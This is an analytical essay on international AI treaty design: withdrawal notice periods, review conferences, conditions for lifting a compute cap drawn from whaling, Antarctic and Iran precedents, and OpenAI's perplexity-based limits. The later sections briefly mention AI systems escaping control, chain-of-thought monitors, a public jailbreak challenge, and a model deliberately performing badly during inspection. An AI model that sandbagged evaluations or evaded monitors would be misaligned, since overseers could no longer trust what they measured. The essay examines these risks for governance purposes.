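Finke proposes a notice period of only four months for withdrawal. He imagines that a country outside the treaty, once far behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and has started to build the facilities. The members want to be free of the cap before that country can overtake them. He assumes that a run at the cap needs roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one frontier facility was finished in about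 four, and Finke bases the notice period on the shorter time. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so most of those treaties require a longer wait.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and the outside country starts building a site for 100,000 chips on 1 January. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the finished site can reach the cap in about 29 days. The table shows how long a member would still have to wait once the outside country could train.

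| Notice period | Member gives notice on | Outside country can start on | Member is free on | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 January | 1 May | 1 May | None |
| 4 months | 1 March | 1 May | 1 July | 2 months |
| 12 months | 1 January | 1 May | 1 January | 8 months |

In eight months, the outside country could complete a single run of more than 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even with four months' notice, members can keep up only if they discover the construction immediately. Finke accepts that the figure depends on construction times and on how well members can monitor or limit other countries' chips.

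His method gives a much shorter notice period, a few weeks, for the lower cap in MIRI's drafts. A site with 1,000 chips can perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and a country could probably install that many in an existing building within weeks. But such a short notice period would hardly delay anyone's exit. Under a strict cap, members would do better to stop outsiders from acquiring chips than to rely on leaving the treaty in time.

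MIRI's 12-month withdrawal period is instead meant to protect the remaining members against the state that leaves. Under Article XV of the book draft, that state must spend the year helping inspectors confirm that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI afterwards. The coalition draft has the same rule and requires the state to remove its monitored chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines from its territory or permanently disable them. If the departing state later tries to build superintelligence, other states may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

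A year should be long enough to move the chips, since both drafts give states only 120 days to bring their clusters under monitoring. The difficulty is getting the departing state to cooperate, because a government that is leaving to build more powerful AI has a strong reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for these duties in earlier withdrawal clauses, and they note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters.

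Another weakness of the coalition draft is that the United States or China, if it withdrew, might be able to block the arrangements for its own chips. The council must approve where the chips go, and it decides by consensus. The article on withdrawal does not suspend the departing state's vote.

A right to leave on these terms gives governments little protection, because a country would have to give up most of its AI industry to use it. This could make governments hesitate to join or lead them to demand a higher cap. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty could realistically develop frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington treaty, which no power could end before 31 December 1936. But any power could then end it for everyone, so it is a better precedent for a long initial commitment than for a treaty that nobody can leave.

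Negotiators could include an escape clause for threats from countries outside the treaty. An escape clause lets a state suspend an obligation temporarily without withdrawing. According to Helfer, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade used one 150 times between 1950 and 1994 to protect industries from sudden increases in imports. An AI treaty could keep the 12 months' notice for withdrawal but suspend the cap for a limited time if inspectors confirmed that an outside country was preparing a training run above it. The inspections and the rest of the treaty would stay in force. MIRI would presumably object that a run above the cap is just as dangerous when a member carries it out.

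The text should also prevent a state from suspending its notice of withdrawal and later resuming it with only the remaining days to run. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended the announcement that June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and declared that it would be free of the treaty the next day. Many governments do not recognise the withdrawal, but they had almost no time to respond. An AI treaty could require a state that suspends its notice to serve a new, full notice period if it later decides to withdraw.

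Some states stop complying without giving notice. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, although the treaty had no procedure for suspension. A notice period cannot protect members against this, so they need inspections that quickly reveal when a state has stopped cooperating.

### What a three-year review could add

Both MIRI drafts require a review conference three years after the treaty takes effect and every three years after that. Scher and colleagues chose three years instead of the usual five because AI changes quickly, and they say the interval may need to be even shorter. Review conferences can't realistically meet often enough to set thresholds, since better training methods could make a fixed cap far too loose within three years. The technical body therefore has to adjust the thresholds between conferences.

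A conference could instead examine how the technical body has used its powers. Suppose the director-general made six emergency changes in three years and the council let four lapse. The parties could ask whether the changes had responded to real emergencies or had been used to bypass the council. They could also discuss matters that the technical body cannot settle, such as the council's membership or a new way of building dangerous AI that the treaty does not cover. *Article XIV* of the book draft requires a formal amendment to change the treaty's purposes or voting procedures, and a review would be a good time to prepare one.

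The three-year interval also has a political advantage. Every four-year American presidential term would include at least one review, whereas a conference held every five years could miss a whole term. Each new administration would have to take part in the treaty's work and hear other governments' complaints before deciding whether to stay.

The review conference would probably matter more in the coalition draft than in the book draft, whose parties already meet at least once a year. In the coalition draft, it is the only meeting to which the council must invite every party. But the conference has no power to decide anything. The council calls it and can ignore its conclusions, as it can any proposed amendment. Many parties would wait three years for this discussion, and the United States and China would not have to act on it.

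Earlier reviews justify modest expectations. Scher and colleagues point out that states have adapted the Non-Proliferation Treaty through its reviews without amending it, and that reviews of the Biological Weapons Convention have produced voluntary confidence-building measures. But the ABM Treaty's five-yearly reviews did not prevent the United States from withdrawing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's parties achieved the most in 1995, when they had to decide whether the treaty would continue.

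An AI treaty could create some of that pressure without letting the cap expire. For example, the director-general's emergency power could lapse after each review unless a majority of all parties renewed it, while the existing thresholds stayed in force. Countries outside the council would then have bargaining power, and the technical body would have to defend its record. If the vote failed, the body could still propose changes through the ordinary procedure, but it could not act alone in an emergency until the parties restored the power.

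## Conditions for lifting a restriction

Negotiators can write a relaxation condition into a treaty, which states what must be true before a restriction loosens or ends. This is meant to avoid both a fixed end date that lifts the restriction while the danger remains and an open-ended restriction that continues long after the danger has passed. Finke looked for such conditions in nine arms-control and environmental treaties. None stated criteria for ending the treaty altogether, and their exit rules mainly dealt with a single state leaving early.

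A compute cap is easy to relax in steps, for example from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and raising it far above any run that developers could afford ends it in practice. Deciding when to raise it is harder. Four agreements outside Finke's survey each set terms for ending one particular restriction. They differ in who judges whether the condition is met, what happens if nobody decides, and which side has to win a vote.

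### The zero catch limits on whaling

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits under a 1946 convention. In July 1982, after hunters had reduced several species to a small fraction of their former numbers, it set all commercial catch limits to zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. It also committed to complete a comprehensive assessment of whale stocks by 1990 and then consider other limits.

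Any change to the catch limits needs three quarters of the votes cast. The zero limits passed in 1982 by 25 votes to 7, one more vote in favour than they needed. The same rule has protected them since, because the whaling countries now need three quarters of the votes to raise a limit above zero.

By 1990 the International Whaling Commission's scientists had assessed only a few whale stocks, and the zero catch limits stayed in place. The scientists were also designing a method for calculating safe catches that used only past catches and estimates of current whale numbers, since biologists could measure little else reliably. They tested rival formulas in computer simulations of 100 years of whaling, including cases in which the catch records were wrong or the environment deteriorated. The formula they chose allows no catch from a stock below 54 per cent of its estimated original size.

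In 1993 the commission declined to adopt the method, and the chair of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. A year later the commission accepted the method but refused to use it until members had agreed on how to enforce the limits, including rules for inspectors and observers. Those talks reached an impasse in 2006. By then many members opposed all commercial whaling, so better evidence about whale numbers could not change their votes.

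Japan made a last attempt in 2018, when it proposed catch limits for abundant stocks and lost by 41 votes to 27. With 68 votes cast, a change to the limits needed 51, so 18 opponents could have blocked it. Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Norway was never bound by the 1982 decision because it objected in time. It has hunted commercially since 1993 and sets its catch limits with a version of the scientists' method.

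The 1982 text required the commission to assess the stocks and "consider" new limits, but did not specify any result that would oblige it to raise them. This was closer to a promise of a review than to a condition for lifting the ban. The scientists did most of what governments had asked, but the ban could continue without any action by the governments that supported it.

### Mining in Antarctica

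The environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, signed in Madrid in 1991, prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources in Antarctica except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. Until January 2048, 50 years after the protocol took effect, changing the ban requires the agreement of all consultative parties, the states that vote on Antarctic matters because they do substantial research there. After that date, any of them can request a review conference.

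The conference could then adopt a change by a majority of all parties, including three quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. Three quarters of the current consultative parties would have to ratify it, including all 26 of the 1991 states. There are 29 consultative parties, so three quarters is only 22, and the requirement that all 26 ratify is harder to meet. Any one of the 26, such as Chile or New Zealand, could block the change by not ratifying it.

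The protocol also keeps the ban in place unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force that includes an agreed way to judge whether any mining would be acceptable and on what terms. Such a regime is difficult to establish. Governments spent six years negotiating a mining convention and adopted it in 1988, but abandoned it after Australia and France turned against it in 1989.

If a change adopted by the conference has not taken effect within three years, any party can give notice and leave the protocol two years later. For a change adopted in January 2049, the earliest exit would be in January 2054. The United States had pressed for such an exit before it would sign.

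An AI treaty could borrow the requirement for a replacement regime. Its cap on training would then stay in force until governments had agreed on licences, inspections and security rules for larger runs, so lifting the cap would not leave developers without rules. But a government that wanted to keep the cap forever could do so by refusing to agree on the replacement.

### Restrictions on Iran that ended by date

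The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined a condition with a date. UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme would end in October 2023, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. The UN arms embargo had the same condition but an earlier date, October 2020. The IAEA reaches this "broader conclusion" about a country only after checking for undeclared material and activities, which can take years.

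Both restrictions on Iran were due to end on a fixed date or when inspectors reached a favourable conclusion, whichever came first. Inspectors could therefore end the restrictions early, but could not extend them by withholding that conclusion. They never reached it, and both restrictions ended on their fixed dates. By October 2023, the United States had left the nuclear deal and Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent. Ending the restrictions at the later of the date and the conclusion would have kept the pressure on Iran, but Iran would have been unlikely to accept restrictions that might last forever if inspectors were never satisfied.

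The deal's other protection was a procedure for restoring UN sanctions, known as snapback. A participant that considered Iran in serious breach could notify the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because a permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution but could not veto their return.

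Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same vote. The sanctions, including the arms and missile restrictions, returned on the night of 27 September, three weeks before the power to restore them was due to lapse. Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the return was lawful, which weakens the sanctions' effect.

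A similar procedure could make governments more willing to raise a compute cap. If the cap had risen from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP and one of several named governments reported a dangerous model, the lower cap could return after a few days unless the council voted to keep the higher one. But the restored cap would apply only to new training. Developers would still have the models they had trained under the higher cap, and thieves might have copies.

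### The ban on dumping radioactive waste

The 1972 London Convention on dumping at sea originally prohibited only the most radioactive waste. In November 1993, weeks after a Russian ship dumped liquid nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan, the parties extended the ban to less radioactive waste, which states could previously dump with a permit. The extended ban took effect in February 1994. Within 25 years of that date, and every 25 years after, the parties must complete a scientific study of the less radioactive waste and review its place on the list of banned substances.

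The first deadline passed in February 2019, and the parties left the ban unchanged. The next is in February 2044. Lifting the ban would require a two-thirds vote. Even a reassuring study would not oblige any party to vote for lifting it, because the parties may also consider any other factors they think appropriate.

The dumping ban's default rule is nearly the same as the whaling commission's but has caused much less conflict. States had already stopped most dumping under a voluntary pause from 1983, and they could store the waste on land, so few governments had a reason to demand an end to the ban. Companies and governments that expected large profits or military advantages from AI would press to relax restrictions from the beginning.

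| Restriction | Who judges the condition | If nobody decides | Who must win a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling | The commission, advised by scientists | Catch limits stay at zero | Supporters of whaling, by three quarters |
| Antarctic mining | The parties | The ban continues | Supporters of mining, who also need ratifications and a mining regime |
| Arms and missile restrictions on Iran | The IAEA, but only for an early end | The restrictions end on a fixed date | After a complaint, supporters of keeping sanctions lifted |
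| Dumping radioactive waste | The parties, after a scientific study | The ban continues | Supporters of dumping, by two thirds |

### MIRI's conditions for ending a halt

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions in MIRI's coalition draft but leave the details open. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would need a record of solving problems over several years. Experts would have to agree that its methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous models, and development would have to proceed cautiously in a single, globally monitored project. Leaders could also require progress on unemployment, concentration of power and instability between states.

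These conditions could take decades to meet. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short, and nobody knows how hard alignment is. They therefore want an agreement that allows a long halt, which leaders could end sooner if alignment proved easier. They also foresee that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project succeeding during the halt against the danger of ending the halt and building superintelligence themselves.

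Some people who share MIRI's fears object that this is not an exit plan. They favour a controlled takeoff, in which governments jointly let developers build more capable models step by step, as long as the developers can show that each model stays under control. Researchers could then use the stronger models to study alignment. These critics think MIRI's restrictions on research would slow the work that has to succeed before the halt can end. They also doubt that a halt would last 30 years, and report that it often broke down in their war games.

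Defenders reply that the agreement creates a body that can change the rules. That body can raise the cap when researchers produce a convincing safety case, which is an organised argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. It could also approve a large experiment if independent experts confirmed that safety research needed it. More specific conditions written today would be guesses about science that does not exist yet. Both camps expect people to build superintelligence eventually.

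The disagreement is largely about whether AI systems can help with alignment before anyone has solved it. Scher and colleagues consider it irresponsible to rely on such help. Early systems might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also have to be confident that the systems were trustworthy, or that they could get useful work from untrustworthy ones. A short pause might be enough if the approach succeeded, but if it failed, each step of a controlled takeoff would increase the danger.

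The defenders are right that a body with the power to raise the cap provides a way to lift the restriction, but the International Whaling Commission could also raise its limits and never did. MIRI's suggested conditions do not require the council to act when experts consider them met, and under the coalition draft either the United States or China could refuse.

### Finke's criteria

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy means that a condition holds only when the danger has really fallen. This must remain true even if companies try to meet the condition's wording without serving its purpose, or if someone who wants the cap to stay tries to stop them. Verifiability means that all parties can tell when the condition holds and trust the evidence. Preservation of sovereignty means that a government keeps a plausible way out if its own view of the risk changes. Precedent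 means that similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

How governments would rank accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent depends on what they believe about AI. Finke assumes that they would fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and would also expect large economic gains from it. Such governments would care most about accuracy, because wrongly lifting a restriction could be dangerous and wrongly keeping one could forfeit those gains. He puts sovereignty next, then verifiability and precedent.

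| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
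| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

The ratings are Finke's own judgements, and some look generous. He rates the absence of AI incidents as medium in accuracy and high in verifiability, but he also calls it weak evidence and warns that somebody could cause incidents deliberately to keep the cap in place. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If a treaty required fewer than 100 incidents a year to lift the cap, a wave of AI-assisted fraud unrelated to superintelligence could keep it in force. A year with few incidents from today's models would also be little evidence of how safe much larger models would be.

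Progress in preparedness is the only condition for lifting the cap that has high accuracy. Preparedness includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, for example through plans for sudden unemployment. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the cap. Governments might not accept its estimate as decisive, because they could weigh the risks differently or be more cautious than the experts. The council could instead check whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, for example by proving mathematically that a type of system could not produce certain harmful outputs.

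A practical test would be easier to write, but its result could be misleading. Finke describes a trial in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had required only that no tester succeed on all ten, the first trial would have met the condition, and the second would have shown that the protection was inadequate.

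### Five years to choose the conditions

Finke recommends that governments adopt the cap immediately and choose the conditions for lifting it later, since nobody can yet write a good condition. He thinks AI moves too fast for states to postpone restrictions while they study the problem, as they did in the 1985 ozone convention. With the cap in place, governments would also see how it affected safety research, which would help them choose better conditions.

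A new organisation would propose conditions for lifting the restriction during the agreement's five-year term and later judge whether they had been met. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. Governments would have to accept the conditions, because the organisation acting alone might make them too strict or too lax for some governments. If governments could not agree in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

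This order has an advantage over the whaling commission's. Governments would vote on the conditions before they knew when anyone would meet them, and the organisation would apply them afterwards. A government could still object to a finding, but it would have to argue that the organisation had misapplied conditions the government itself had accepted.

The default is much riskier. Suppose the agreement starts in January 2028 and the organisation proposes conditions in 2032. China accepts them, but the United States rejects both the conditions and an extension. The cap then ends in January 2033, regardless of the state of alignment research. Refusal would therefore favour opponents of the cap, whereas on the whaling commission it favours supporters of the ban. Finke would accept this because governments might not sign an agreement they cannot leave, but it sacrifices accuracy, which he ranks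 highest.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits that rise

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI suggested a condition for relaxing limits on AI across the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insist that developers should keep building smarter AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits could rise as safety measures improve and people's own abilities grow. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

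OpenAI had proposed limits before. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI capabilities grew each year, and that the world would probably need an authority like the IAEA to inspect the most powerful systems. The new proposal ties progress to safeguards instead of setting a yearly limit, but it leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported.

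OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on a measure called perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model that always gave the correct token a one in four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model that always gave it a one in two chance would have a perplexity of 2. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay published eight days before the proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that progress on this measure is the key to understanding progress in AI (Pachocki, 2026).

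OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which falls as models improve. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could usefully reason in steps. OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. Pachocki expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

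That uncertainty is a reason to stop at a given level of perplexity rather than wait for a dangerous ability to appear. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes an older approach, in which a developer promises to have particular safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure ordinary users could not get such help from it. The promise works only if someone has thought of the ability and tests for it. A limit at 0.70 would apply even to abilities nobody had predicted.

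A perplexity limit would also stay useful longer than a compute cap, because developers who found a more efficient training method would still have to stop at the same score. They measure their progress during training, so they could halt a run when it reached the limit. An employee of METR, which tests AI models, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but considered it much better than compute alone for this reason (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

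Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure for treaty thresholds, several of which Pachocki listed himself, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Developers test their models on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Letting a model reason at length before it answers can make it far more capable without changing its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in ability, so a treaty would have to place its later thresholds closer together. InfoCom noted that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores, which come from the company's internal code.

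To check a compute cap, inspectors can at least count chips and measure electricity. To check a limit on perplexity, they would need access to the model and secret test texts, and a developer might still make its model predict badly on purpose during an inspection.

The condition for passing the first limit is even less clear than the limit. Pachocki, quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, asks developers to wait until their ability to understand and monitor AI achieves "a certain concrete milestone". One possibility is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. But according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure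 it, or who would verify it.

Without an outside judge, each company could decide that its own monitoring was good enough. The FATF, by contrast, sends assessors to a country before removing it from the grey list. Competition would make self-certification especially unreliable. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 without knowing, it said, whether its rivals had comparable standards. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for laws requiring independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Such laws could provide the outside judge that OpenAI's plan lacks, at least within one country.

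### Expert consensus and the whaling precedent

Scher and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty keep its cap at 10²⁴ FLOP until experts agree that alignment methods would work for superintelligence. The whaling restriction remained even after scientists agreed on a comparable question, how to allow some hunting safely. An AI panel would start with weaker evidence. The whaling scientists could simulate a century of hunting, and later surveys would reveal a mistake while there were still whales left. Alignment researchers can test their methods on today's models, but they cannot be sure that the results will hold for a much more capable system.

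The definition of consensus would cause disputes. If a panel had 20 members and consensus required all of them, one sceptic could keep the cap in place indefinitely. If 15 were enough, governments would fight over the appointments. A government eager to resume training could nominate optimists, and one that was behind in AI development could nominate sceptics to gain time.

A restriction might stay in place even if the panel unanimously agreed that the conditions for lifting it had been met. The International Whaling Commission accepted its scientists' method but then made its use depend on an agreement about inspections. An AI council could likewise accept that alignment was solved and then ask for a plan on unemployment or the concentration of power, which are both on MIRI's list of possible extra requirements. These may be good reasons to wait. But if governments can add conditions at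 any time, a developer or a rival state has little reason to believe that meeting the existing ones will end the restriction. The treaty could prevent this by requiring a large majority in a separate vote to add a condition.

A review body would not help with governments that never wanted the cap to end. Some opponents of superintelligence think nobody should ever build it, much as some members of the International Whaling Commission oppose all commercial whaling. If the treaty's stated purpose allowed for both a pause and a permanent ban, both groups could sign it and discover their disagreement only when the experts reported. States that had joined for a pause might then leave, as Japan left the whaling commission. A state that left an AI treaty to build superintelligence could endanger everyone, whereas Japan's departure mainly affected whales in its own waters.

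A treaty could instead let the experts' finding take effect unless governments rejected it, as the International Seabed Authority does with mining applications. The outcome could then depend on how many votes rejection required. In the International Whaling Commission's 2018 vote, 41 of the 68 votes cast were against new catch limits. If the scientists' method had applied automatically unless governments rejected it, those 41 votes would have been enough to block it by simple majority, but not by a two-thirds majority, which would have required 46.

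For AI, such a rule would require great trust in the panel, because nobody could correct a mistaken finding once a developer had built an uncontrollable system. The treaty could reduce the danger by letting each finding raise the cap only threefold and requiring new tests before the next increase. That would help only if the models became dangerous gradually enough for the tests to detect it, which the experts would also have to judge before recommending the first increase.
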